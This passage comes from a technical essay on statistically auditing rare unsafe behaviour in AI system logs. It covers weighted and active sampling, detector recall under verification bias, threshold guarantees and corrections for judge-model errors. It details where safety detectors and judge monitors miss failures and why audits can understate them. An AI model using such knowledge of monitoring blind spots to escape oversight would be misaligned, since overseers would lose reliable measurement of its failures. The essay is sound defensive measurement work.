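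They are worth more than that for counting failures, because most failures are among the flagged records, which have small weights. If flagged records failed no more often than others, the standard deviation would rise from 630 to about 1,400, compared with 1,000 under random sampling. Relying on a useless detector is therefore less precise than sampling at random, although the estimate stays unbiased.

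### Learning while sampling

The auditor can change the sampling probabilities during the review. In active testing, a model called the surrogate predicts which labels would be most informative, and the auditor draws the next record at random with probabilities based on those predictions. The auditor can update the surrogate after each verdict. Because each draw is still random and its probability is known, the auditor can correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

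The correction is slightly more complicated, because each draw removes a record from the pool and the probabilities keep changing. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimator called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. With N records, M reviews and q_m as the chance that the m-th draw had of picking the record it picked, the verdict gets the weight

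v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1),

and the estimated failure rate is the average of v_m × y_m over all M reviews. At step m there are N − m + 1 records left. A record drawn with exactly the uniform chance, 1/(N − m + 1), gets a weight of 1. A record with twice that chance gets a weight of about a half when M is much smaller than N. If the auditor reviews the whole log (M = N), every weight is 1, as it should be.

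Berrada and colleagues used active testing to estimate the average loss of language models on text classification. Their surrogates were also language models, some smaller and some larger than the model under evaluation. To save computing, they showed each surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it. For the same number of labels, the median error was 32% lower than with random sampling. The method did badly on one combination of model and dataset, where 75% of the 45 examples with the highest loss had wrong labels, because active testing favours examples with high loss. Removing those 45 examples reduced the problem, and removing the 136 with the highest loss, about two thirds of them mislabelled, solved it. An auditor of a deployed system has no such list of bad labels to remove, and correcting for reviewers' errors requires separate methods.

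They also estimated the error from a single run by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the weighted verdicts at random many times and measuring how much the average varies. This does not help with the equal-split audit, because if the 5,000 unflagged verdicts include no failure, the redrawn sets of them won't either.

### Adding predictions for every record

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, extend LURE with a second model that predicts a label for every record. Its average prediction over the whole log is known exactly, so the auditor can check whether the reviewed sample happens to be unusual. The estimate becomes

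LURE estimate of the failure rate − λ × (LURE estimate of the predicted rate − true predicted rate).

Suppose a judge model calls 0.5% of all records failures. In the reviewed sample, after weighting, the judge calls 0.6% of records failures and the reviewers call 0.4% failures. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious records, so the estimate falls from 0.4% to 0.3% with λ = 1, or to 0.35% with λ = 0.5. Even a very inaccurate judge need not bias the result, because its rate in the sample is subtracted from its rate on all records, and the errors in the two rates cancel on average.

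This is a control variate, like the one that Parashar and colleagues used to search for failures. With the best λ, the variance is multiplied by

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between the two LURE estimates over repeated audits. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes a correlation of about 0.87. A badly chosen λ can increase the variance, and if the two estimates vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 helps only when ρ is above 0.5, while λ = 0.5 helps whenever ρ is above 0.25. The auditor can also estimate λ from the reviews, at the cost of a small bias that disappears as they accumulate.

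The method also changes which records to review. It samples more heavily from records whose labels the second model is likely to get wrong, because reviewing a record adds little information when the model already predicts its label well.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested this on two image-classification datasets and four tables of numerical data, with 500 labels and 1,000 repeated runs. It had a lower median error than random sampling and plain LURE everywhere except on one image dataset, where λ = 1 only matched random sampling. On both image datasets, random sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The previous calculation showed the same penalty for a bad detector.

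These tests estimated average losses, to which every image contributes, but the correction may not help with rare failures. In the equal-split audit, the number of flagged records in the sample is fixed at 5,000, so a yes-or-no detector's predictions for the weighted sample always match those for the log, leaving nothing to correct. Nearly all the remaining error comes from whether the sample includes an unflagged failure. Reducing that error would require a model that can identify which unflagged records are likely to be failures.

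### Grouping by the model's own confidence

An auditor without a detector could group records by the audited model's stated confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulates this on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. Because the correct answers are known, the researchers could repeat an audit of GPT-5.5's answers to 1,000 questions 5,000 times and compare each estimate with the true value.

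Stated confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight models in the MMMU-Pro tests, in one case by almost 60 percentage points. But the estimate uses confidence only to sort answers into four groups. It multiplies the accuracy found in each group by that group's share of all answers, then adds up the results. Random sampling within each group keeps the estimate unbiased even if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The estimate is more precise when accuracy differs between groups.

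The paper gives exact errors for the text version of the experiment, on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and reports the same overall pattern on MMMU-Pro, with more variation when there were few labels. With 200 labels, dividing the reviews equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing them in proportion to group size gave 2.46, and the best possible division, which requires knowing the answers, gave 2.41. A plain random sample, with no grouping, would have an error of about 2.8 points. Equal division did much worse because it used most of the labels on small groups that hardly affected the total.

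Dividing reviews in proportion to group size works poorly for rare failures. In the example log, it means reviewing 20 flagged records and 9,980 unflagged ones, which lowers the estimate's standard deviation only from 1,000 to 984. In both cases, the best division makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. On MMLU-Pro, where GPT-5.5 got about a fifth of the answers wrong, the labels' standard deviations were similar enough across groups for size to largely determine the best division, but in the example log they differ by a factor of 44.

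Since an auditor does not know these standard deviations, Choi and colleagues also describe a two-stage version. A pilot of ten reviews per group gives rough estimates, which are used to divide the remaining reviews between the groups. The final calculation counts the pilot verdicts as they are and scales up only the second-stage verdicts to the records outside the pilot. Averaging all the verdicts together would bias the estimate, because the pilot's results influenced how many reviews each group received afterwards. Ten reviews per group are too few when failures are rare. In the example log, a pilot would find no flagged failure two times in three and would almost never find an unflagged one, so the groups would usually look alike.

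### A system in daily use

Pinterest has run a weighted design every day for more than a year, over a population of up to tens of millions of pictures and videos. Dobi and colleagues give each item j the sampling weight

w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is the number of views that day, s_j is the risk score from an existing safety model, and ν and γ control how much each matters. The small constant ε is the floor that keeps every item in the draw. New items without a score get the day's median score, so they are not left out either. In production, ν and γ are both 1.

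The draw needs only one pass through the data. For each item j with weight w_j, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes −log(U)/w_j. It keeps the items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights. If the program also stores the cut-off τ, anyone can later calculate each item's approximate chance of selection as 1 − exp(−w_j × τ).

With p_j as the probability of drawing item j, the estimated prevalence is

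(sum of C_j × Y_j / p_j) / (sum of C_j / p_j),

where Y_j is 1 for an item that violates the policy. When ν and γ are 1, the views cancel and each item counts roughly in proportion to 1/s_j. Suppose that a sample of four pictures has scores of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first violates the policy. A quarter of the sample is violating, but the weighted estimate is 1.25 / (1.25 + 10 + 10 + 10) = 4%.

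Using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 for three policies, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues do not publish the true rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much narrower the production intervals became. They did measure the narrowing in a simulation, which drew a sample of 10,000 from 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating.

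| Exponent γ on the risk score | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | About 1.85 | Not reported |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | About 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.9 | About 1% |

Going from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, forty times the share in the population, but the interval was over 1.5 times as wide as at γ = 0, where the score isn't used. A few items with low scores and very large weights dominated each estimate.

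The square-root rule applies to the probability of failure, and this score is not a probability, so an exponent between 1 and 2 does not contradict the rule. With the score distributions in the simulation, an item's odds of violating the policy are proportional to (s/(1 − s))^4.5. At low scores, the square root of the probability therefore grows roughly as s^2.25, and γ = 4 is close to sampling in proportion to the probability itself. An auditor with an uncalibrated detector cannot derive the best exponent from the rule and has to try a few. Dobi and colleagues start a new policy with γ at 0 and 1 for several days, then raise it only until the sample contains enough violations, keeping the effective sample size above a set minimum.

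They also simulated a detector whose scores became worse at separating violating from harmless items. The interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The effective sample size did not reflect this loss of precision, staying at 43% and then rising to 49%. But the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%, so Pinterest's dashboards also show the number of violations.

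The smallest weekly change that the system can usually detect, 5% to 6.5% of a policy's average level, follows from the width of the daily intervals. For two separate weeks, with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of noticing a real change,

smallest detectable change ≈ 0.76 × (half-width of the daily interval / average level).

Detecting a 5% change thus requires daily estimates accurate to about 6.6% of the level. The formula assumes errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues treat it as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

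### From platform content to one model's behaviour

Pinterest's system measures content on a platform, regardless of who made it. To apply the method to a log of one model's behaviour, where each record counts once, the auditor sets C_j to 1 and changes nothing else. Storing the selection probabilities is just as useful here, because one sample can then provide separate estimates for, say, image and voice requests.

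The estimates would be less precise in the example system. If its operator logged ten million new records every day and reviewed 10,000 of them by the square-root plan, the daily half-width would be about 95% of the true level. With 70,000 reviews a week, the smallest detectable weekly change would be more than 70% by Pinterest's formula.

Detector drift is also more dangerous when failures are this rare. Suppose the system stays just as unsafe while the detector's recall drops from 80% to 40%, so that it flags 400 of the 1,000 failures. If reviewers check 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged cases, the estimate still averages 1,000 over repeated audits. But in about three audits in four, they would find no failures among the unflagged cases, and the estimate would be roughly 400, half the usual figure. The operator would probably conclude the system had become safer.

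## How can an auditor measure what the detector misses?

A hospital that screens for cancer sends patients with a positive test for a biopsy and sends the others home. Its doctors soon learn how often a positive test is right, but they rarely find out how many cancers the test missed. Because the test result determines who gets a biopsy, the test seems to catch a larger share of cancers than it does. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias.

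Auditors who review only flagged records have the same problem. In the example log, reviewing 5,000 flagged records should turn up about 200 failures, which gives a sound precision estimate of 4%. But every failure the auditor knows about was flagged, so recall among the reviewed records would be 100% even if the detector missed nine failures in ten.

Adding some unflagged records to the review removes the bias only if the auditor accounts for the fraction reviewed. Suppose a smaller log has 100,000 records with 1,000 failures, and a detector flags 10,000 records, including 400 of the failures. An auditor who reviews all the flagged records and 3,000 random unflagged ones should find the 400 flagged failures and about 20 unflagged ones. Without weighting, the estimated recall is 400/420, or 95%. But each reviewed unflagged record represents 30, so the 20 failures represent 600, and recall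 is 400/1,000, or 40%. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects a failure rate.

### What a clean sample proves

In the ten-million-record log, the equal-split audit usually finds no failures in its 5,000 unflagged reviews. By the rule of three, the detector could still have missed almost 6,000:

missed failures ≤ 3/5,000 × 9,980,000 = 5,988,

recall ≥ 800 / (800 + 5,988) ≈ 12%.

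The detector's true recall is 80%, but the audit can certify only 12%. Reviewing more flagged records would hardly help. The count of 800 unsafe records among those flagged is an estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 706 to 894, but the certified recall would be 10.5% at the low end and only 13% at the high end.

The next table treats the 800 as exact and shows how many unflagged items an auditor must review, without finding a failure, to certify a higher recall. The last column gives the probability that a sample of that size contains no failures when the log contains 200 missed failures.

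| Recall to certify | Missed failures allowed | Clean reviews needed | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5,988 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 25% | 2,400 | 12,475 | 78% |
| 50% | 800 | 37,425 | 47% |
| 70% | 343 | 87,325 | 17% |
| 80% | 200 | 149,700 | 5% |

To have a good chance of success, an auditor has to allow for finding some failures, which requires a much larger sample. For an 80% chance of certifying 70% recall, the auditor would need to review about 850,000 unflagged items and should expect to find about 17 failures.

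The bound is loose because it multiplies a small rate by a huge number of unflagged records. With 5,000 clean reviews, lowering it to 200 missed failures would require the detector to flag 97% of the log, leaving no more than about 333,000 records unflagged. The bound is much tighter for small logs. If only 100,000 records are unflagged, the same number of clean reviews gives a bound of 60 missed failures.

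### Recall under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" here should mean precision and recall, because literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is almost uninformative when violations are rare. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall). A filter that removed nothing would have been 94% accurate. In the example log, flagging nothing would be more accurate than using the detector (99.99% against 99.81%).

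The Act also does not specify which content the figure covers. Wei and colleagues consider including either all visible content or only content that users have reported. The second option would reintroduce verification bias, because violations that nobody reported would not count as missed.

To estimate recall, a platform needs to know how many violations its filter missed. Estimating a violation rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, requires reviewing 1,532 randomly chosen items when the rate is 5.9%, and 95,941 when it is 1 in 1,000. For the example log's unflagged records, where the rate is about 1 in 50,000, it would require 4.8 million.

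Wei and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed with stratified sampling. They use a second classifier to score every comment that the filter left up, then divide the comments into equal-sized groups by score. They use a pilot sample from each group to decide how to divide the remaining reviews among the groups, as in the two-stage plan that Choi and colleagues describe. Before comparing the groups, they add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless comment to each pilot, so that a group with no violations in its pilot still gets some reviews. On the news comments, the best plans needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

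The researchers also applied the method to personal attacks in six Reddit forums, labelling 400 visible comments in each. Moderation recall ranged from 9.9% in r/politics to 83.6% in r/legaladvice. Both figures are upper limits, because the text of removed comments was incomplete and the calculation counts every removed comment as a personal attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten removals there were for a personal attack, recall would be about 34%.

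The published margins of error also look too small. For r/legaladvice, the 95% interval for recall is 81.4% to 86.0%, but the estimate is based on only six attacks among 400 comments. An ordinary interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.55% to 3.2%, which puts recall between 70% and 93%. Stratification should narrow this range by about a fifth, leaving it much wider than the published interval.

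The comments were text, but the method needs only a score for each record, so it would work equally well on images or agent sessions. The main obstacle in the example log is that unsafe behaviour is so rare that even pilot samples of 50 reviews per group would almost certainly find none.

A good second signal could still improve the estimate, but splitting the reviews to use it can lower the recall the auditor can certify. Suppose a mismatch check ranks the unflagged records, and its top 1% contains 150 of the 200 missed failures. An auditor who spends 2,500 reviews on that 1% and 2,500 on the rest should find about four missed failures, while 5,000 random reviews would probably find none. But the auditor cannot know that the check has put most of the failures at the top. Only 2,500 reviews cover the other 9.88 million records, and even if they find no failures, the upper bound on missed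 failures there is 11,856. The certified recall therefore falls from 12% to about 6%, even though the auditor has learned more about the detector's mistakes.

### Choosing a threshold for a recall target

So far the detector's threshold has been fixed, but an auditor can also choose a recall, say 90%, and look for a threshold that achieves it. The obvious method is to review a random sample and pick the highest threshold that catches 90% of the failures in it. In the whole log, that threshold will catch less than 90% of failures about half the time, because a sample is as likely to overstate the detector's recall as not.

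SUPG, the algorithm in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, adds a safety margin. The auditor sets the target recall γ, the number of reviews s, and δ, the acceptable chance of missing the target. Then the algorithm does the following:

1. It sets each record's chance of review by the square-root rule, with the 10% uniform share as insurance against failures with very low scores.
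2. It draws s records with those chances, and reviewers label them.
3. It weights each failure found to undo the uneven sampling.
4. It finds the highest threshold at which the weighted recall in the sample is at least γ.
5. It calculates U, a cautious upper limit for the weighted failures above that threshold, and L, a cautious lower limit for those below it. Each limit is the sample average plus or minus its standard deviation times √(2 ln(2/δ)/s).
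6. It raises the target to γ′ = U/(U + L), and finds the highest threshold that reaches γ′ in the sample.
7. It returns every record above that threshold, along with any other failures the reviewers found.

The raised target allows for the chance that the sample contains too few low-scoring failures. Suppose auditors find 100 failures in 10,000 equally weighted reviews, the target is 90%, and δ is 5%. Ninety of the failures lie above the first threshold and ten below. Step 6 then raises the target to 98.8%, so the final threshold has to catch 99 of the 100 failures.

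The algorithm's developers compared it with uncorrected thresholds on images, video, text and synthetic data, running each method 100 times. Uncorrected thresholds missed the 90% recall target in up to half of the runs, while SUPG stayed within its 5% limit for missed targets. Uncorrected thresholds did worst in a search for 50 hummingbird pictures among 50,000 images, where recall fell as low as 20%. A uniform sample of 1,000 of those images, the labelling budget used for this set elsewhere in the paper, would contain one hummingbird on average.

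Thresholds carried over from older data also did badly, even when the researchers had set them using every label in that data. With a recall target of 95%, such a threshold caught 54% of the hummingbirds in pictures with artificial fog added and 89% of the cars in a street video from a different day. SUPG, with fresh reviews of the new data, averaged 100% and 96% on the same two tests.

### When few failures turn up

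SUPG's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it is proved only as the sample size grows without limit. Its developers found it reliable above 100 reviews, but *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) reports cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, when the allowed failure rate was 10%.

The example log shows how that can happen. If the detector gives flagged and unflagged records scores that match their true failure rates, SUPG would review about 740 flagged and 9,260 unflagged records. It would find about 30 flagged failures and, 83% of the time, no unflagged ones. With no sampled failures below the threshold, L is zero with no apparent uncertainty, and the algorithm returns the 20,000 flagged records as meeting a 90% recall target, although their actual recall is 80%. In the other 17% of audits, a single unflagged failure counts as more than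 1,000, and the algorithm returns all ten million records, which is useless to the auditor. SUPG would therefore miss its target in five audits out of six, even with δ set to 5%.

Each failure in a random sample is one observation of recall, because it scores above a given threshold with a probability equal to the recall at that threshold. Harmless records add nothing, so the number of failures in the sample matters far more than the number of reviews. If a detector's recall is below 90%, the chance that it catches all of n randomly chosen failures is less than 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 29. An auditor therefore needs at least 29 randomly sampled failures, all caught by the detector, to certify a recall of 90% with 95% confidence. In the example log, finding that many takes about 290,000 random reviews. The 30 flagged failures that SUPG finds don't count as such a sample, because SUPG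 was much more likely to draw flagged records.

Zeighami and colleagues replace SUPG's margin with a statistical test that is valid for samples of any size, so their method, BARGAIN, meets its recall guarantee. They also prove that when a dataset has few positives, no method of the kind they study can both guarantee a recall target on every possible dataset and return a set with good precision.

BARGAIN avoids this problem by weakening the guarantee. The user chooses a minimum density β, and BARGAIN spends half of its reviews searching for a score below which failures are rarer than β. It ignores everything under that score and applies the recall target to the rest. This is sensible when low-scoring records contain practically no failures, as in two of the real datasets examined in the paper, but it is risky in a large audit. About 300 clean reviews are enough to show that fewer than 1% of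 a group are failures, but 1% of the example log's unflagged records would be 99,800 failures, a hundred times the number in the whole log, so the ignored records could easily contain a blind spot.

A valid guarantee also doesn't limit how many records the auditor gets back. In tests of SUPG, the recall guarantee held when noise was added to a detector's scores, but more of the returned records were harmless. With a useless detector, catching 90% of the failures means returning about 90% of the log. Even with the example detector, if the 200 missed failures are scattered evenly among the unflagged records, raising recall from 80% to 90% would mean returning half of the unflagged records. The returned set would grow from 20,000 records to about five million.

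### Counting the overlap between two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Auditors can use this method, called capture-recapture, with two detectors in place of the two catches.

Suppose that reviewers confirm 400 failures among the first detector's flags and 300 among the second's, with 240 in both groups. The first detector caught 240 of the second's 300 failures, or 80%. If it catches 80% of all failures, its 400 are 80% of the total:

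estimated total = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

The two detectors together found 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different failures, so they missed about 40. The auditor can estimate this without reviewing any records that both detectors left unflagged, which makes the method attractive when unflagged failures are as rare as 1 in 50,000 records.

The estimate is reliable only if the detectors miss failures independently. If the log contains another 500 failures of a kind that neither detector can recognise, the counts are still 400, 300 and 240, and the estimate is still 500, but the number of unseen failures is 540 rather than 40. Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, points out that a model's silent errors can be correlated with features such as bad weather. Two detectors that both overlook pedestrians in heavy rain would still agree well on dry footage, and the estimate would not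 include the cases they both missed in the rain.

Milder overlap is enough to ruin the estimate. The earlier pair of detectors each catch 800 of 1,000 failures. Their misses have a correlation of 0.39, so 103 failures escape both. Together they find 897 failures, about 703 of which both catch. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at 800 × 800 / 703, or about 911, leaving 14 unseen. That total is only 9% too low, but the estimate of unseen failures is too low by a factor of seven.

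An auditor cannot tell from two detectors' counts whether their misses are independent. The three counts are the failures found by the first detector alone, by the second alone and by both. The method uses all three to estimate three unknowns, each detector's recall and the total number of failures, so no information is left to test independence. A third detector would allow some checking for overlap between pairs, but a blind spot that all three share would still go undetected.

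The formula can also overestimate the total. If one detector looks for nudity and the other for dangerous medical advice, they would flag few of the same failures, and the estimate would be far too high. When two detectors look for the same kinds of failure and probably miss many of the same cases, the estimate is better read as a rough minimum.

A random sample is the only "second detector" certain to be independent of the first. Capture-recapture then means checking what share of the failures in the random sample the first detector flagged, so the auditor again needs at least 29 failures in the sample.

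### Rechecking what a judge passed

When a judge model does the first review, a second model can recheck the records the judge passed. Liu, He and colleagues did this in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) for agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator and shop on a simulated website. The agents had learned from demonstrations written with a guide in view, and they sometimes kept citing the guide after the researchers removed it. One agent decided to search a desk "according to the skills", although it had been given none. The researchers counted a test run as a failure if it contained at least one such reference.

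The first judge, Kimi-K2.7-Code, examined every turn twice, with a third call to settle disagreements. People agreed with 255 of 260 passages that it had marked as failures, which supports its precision but does not show how many failures it missed. To look for missed failures, Liu and colleagues took 1,245 runs that the judge had passed, from two versions of the agent on the two tasks, and had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recheck all 21,419 turns. It flagged five runs, and people confirmed all five as failures, so the judge had wrongly passed at least 0.40% of the 1,245 runs.

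| Agent on the shopping task | Failure rate before the recheck | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| Training corrected to remove the references | 3.4% | 3.8% |

Including the missed failures barely changes the comparison between the two agents. Over 500 runs per agent, the first agent's count rises from 230 failures to 231, and the second's from 17 to 19. But two misses are over a tenth of the second agent's corrected total, so a few misses distort the measured failure rate more when a system is safer.

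The recheck was informative partly because failures were common. The first judge had already found 303 in these four sets of runs, about one run in five, so its recall was at most 303/308, or 98.4%, if all 303 were genuine. A judge with the same recall would miss 16 of the 1,000 failures in the example log. Rechecking 1,245 randomly chosen records that it had passed would almost certainly find none of them. (The study also counted misleading references, which appear in the agent's text, and an unsafe click may be harder for both models to recognise.)

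People reviewed only the five disagreements, so any failure that both models passed went uncounted. Reviewing a small random sample of the 1,240 runs that both models passed would have given an upper limit on the number of these failures. If people had reviewed 300 and found no failures, that limit would have been about 12 by the rule of three, and the first judge's recall would have been at least about 95%.

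An auditor can also test the second model by mixing known failures into the records it rechecks. If it recognised only half of them, the five misses it found would suggest a true total of about ten. That estimate is probably still too low, because the first judge caught the known failures, so they are likely easier to recognise than the ones it missed.

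## What if reviewers' verdicts are wrong or cannot be obtained?

Most of the estimates so far have assumed that every verdict is correct. Suppose instead that a judge model gives the verdicts, and that the operator can afford to run it on all ten million records in the example log. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly calls only 0.1% of harmless records failures. With p as the prevalence, r as the judge's recall and f as its false positive rate, the share of records that it calls failures is

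J = p × r + (1 − p) × f = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00109.

The judge's verdicts give a failure rate of 0.109%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. The 100 failures that it misses barely offset the 9,999 harmless records that it wrongly counts as failures. The two kinds of error would cancel out only if f were 0.001%, meaning that the judge wrongly counted one harmless record in 100,000.

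Human reviewers make false positives too, and weighting can multiply their effect. In the audit with 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged reviews, a reviewer with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly label about five unflagged records as failures. Each counts as 1,996 failures, so together they add almost 10,000 to an estimate that should be 1,000. The same reviewer's mistakes among the flagged records add only about 20. A design like Pinterest's, where a multimodal model gives the verdicts, has the same weakness.

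Few verdicts are "failure", so getting a second opinion on each takes little time. If two reviewers each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and err independently, both will call a harmless record a failure one time in a million, which adds only about ten failures to the estimate. Correlated errors weaken this check, just as correlated misses make a second detector less useful. With a correlation of 0.39, the average for the nine judge models described earlier, about 3,900 false failures remain in the estimate even after the second opinion. This figure is only a rough guide, because the correlation covers all errors, not just false positives. A person checking a model's verdicts is probably a better second reviewer than another model.

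### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditor knows r and f, the formula for J can be solved for the true failure rate:

p = (J − f) / (r − f).

This is the 1978 Rogan-Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires r to be greater than f. In the example log, it corrects 0.109% back to 0.01%.

The correction works reasonably well when failures are common. Mohl and colleagues had AI scanners search benchmark transcripts for flaws, including cases where the agent could see the answers. For this flaw, the scanner running on GPT-5.4 had a recall of 70%, a false positive rate of 16% and a precision of 39%. These figures imply that it flagged about 23% of transcripts when about 13% had the flaw. The 95% interval for the false positive rate ran from 14% to 18%, and using those values instead would give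 corrected rates of 16% and 9%, which is a wide range but still useful.

In the example log, much smaller mistakes make the result useless.

| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected failure rate | Failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (correct) | 90% (correct) | 0.0100% | 1,000 |
| 0.09% | 90% | 0.0211% | 2,112 |
| 0.11% | 90% | −0.0011% | −112 |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.0113% | 1,125 |

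An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate doubles the estimated rate of unsafe behaviour or makes it negative, whereas recall can be off by ten percentage points and change the estimate by only an eighth.

Measuring the judge's false positive rate, f, to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384,000 reviews of harmless records. Even then, f may change. Suppose the judge wrongly calls 0.05% of harmless text requests and 0.25% of harmless image requests failures. If a quarter of requests contain images, f is 0.10%. If that share rises to 30%, f is 0.11%, and the failure rate will appear to have doubled to an auditor who still uses the old value. A value of f from a published benchmark is even less likely to be close enough, because the benchmark's images and requests are quite different.

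### Combining the judge with human reviews

Other corrections avoid estimating r and f separately. Prediction-powered inference takes the share of the whole log that the judge marks as failures and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people reviewed. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add this correction, with λ = 1, to active testing. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples.

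PPI++, a tuned version, multiplies the judge's contribution by the λ that minimises the variance. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no verdicts, no method is more precise in large samples without further assumptions about the judge. Their formulas give the following results for the example log when people review 10,000 random records and the judge examines every record.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimated number of failures |
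|---|---|
| Human reviews only, ignoring the judge | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | About 3,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) | About 3,200 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | About 960 |

Two of the three corrections are more than three times as noisy as an estimate that ignores the judge. The random reviews should contain about ten of the judge's false positives but only one failure, so uncertainty about the false positives accounts for most of the noise. The formulas make Rogan-Gladen look better than it is, because 37% of such samples would contain no failure from which to estimate recall.

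PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts very little weight. The best λ is about 0.083, almost exactly the judge's precision (900 correct verdicts of failure out of 10,899). Each record flagged as a failure therefore counts as roughly a twelfth of one. The judge would be more useful as a detector for choosing which records people review. Sampling by the square-root rule with the example detector lowered the standard deviation to 485.

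### Using bounds on the judge's error rates

To do better than PPI++, the auditor must know something about the judge beyond what the random reviews reveal. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, propose a method that needs only a range for r and a range for f. When a person and the judge both examine a record, there are four possible outcomes, with these probabilities:

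| | Judge: failure | Judge: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Person: failure | p × r | p × (1 − r) |
| Person: harmless | (1 − p) × f | (1 − p) × (1 − f) |

When only the judge examines a record, it calls the record a failure with probability J. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observed verdicts, and the maximum likelihood estimates are the values of p, r and f that maximise this product. The program starts from the rates in the human-labelled records and adjusts all three values in small steps that raise the likelihood. In the constrained version, whenever a step takes r or f outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit.

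Without the ranges, the method is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. If the auditor knew r and f exactly, the standard deviation in the example log would fall from about 960 failures to about 115. Nearly all of this gain comes from knowing f. Shen and colleagues prove that a small error in r matters p/(1 − p) times as much as an equal error in f, which is about one ten-thousandth as much when one record in 10,000 is a failure.

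If f is fixed at the wrong value, the estimate stays biased however many records the judge examines. Fixing f at 0.01 percentage points above its true value lowers the estimate by about 1,100 failures. By the paper's formulas, an auditor with 10,000 human reviews gains from fixing f only if the chosen value is within about 0.009 percentage points of the true one.

A range is safer than a single value, but someone has to find one that is both narrow and correct. In the experiments on real data, the ranges came from the human-labelled records themselves. Ten false positives in 10,000 reviews would put f between 0.048% and 0.184%, with 95% confidence. Even if the auditor also knew that r was 90%, this range for f would allow anywhere from zero to about 6,800 failures in the log. The same reviews find one failure on average, which already limits the total to about 5,600, so the range for f does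 not narrow the estimate further.

The method did improve estimates when failures were common. Shen and colleagues tested it on text, including answers from the language model Alpaca-7B that people had marked as safe or unsafe. It reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A second version, which sorts records into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates r and f separately in each, reduced the error by more than 30% when there were few human labels. An auditor could similarly group a multimodal log by input type, since the judge's errors are likely to differ between images and text.

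The main simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%, but a smaller test included rates of 1% and 2%. In one version of this test, the judge gave 10,000 verdicts with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. When the true failure rate was 1% and there were between 25 and 100 human labels, the estimates averaged about 2%. With 100 labels, the root mean square error was 7.7 percentage points, while counting the failures among those labels would have an error of about one point. Six estimates close to 100% in 1,000 runs would be enough to explain the larger error. When the true rate was 2%, the constrained method was slightly better than counting, with an error of 1.2 points against 1.4.

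Shen and colleagues warn that the data may not be enough to determine the three values when the human labels include very few failures. At a failure rate of 1%, more than a third of samples of 100 labels contain no failures. The failure rate in the example log is 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

### Checking every verdict of failure

People can remove most false positives by checking every record that the judge flags as a failure. The example log has 10,899 such records, slightly more than the review budget. If the people made no mistakes, they would confirm 900 failures and leave undetected only the 100 that the judge missed.

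Mohl and colleagues assume this kind of checking when they calculate how many transcripts a scanner must examine. If confirmed failures are the only ones that count, the chance that a random record yields one is p × r. The chance of finding none in n records is therefore (1 − p × r)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of about

p ≤ 3 / (n × r).

This is the rule of three with an allowance for missed failures.

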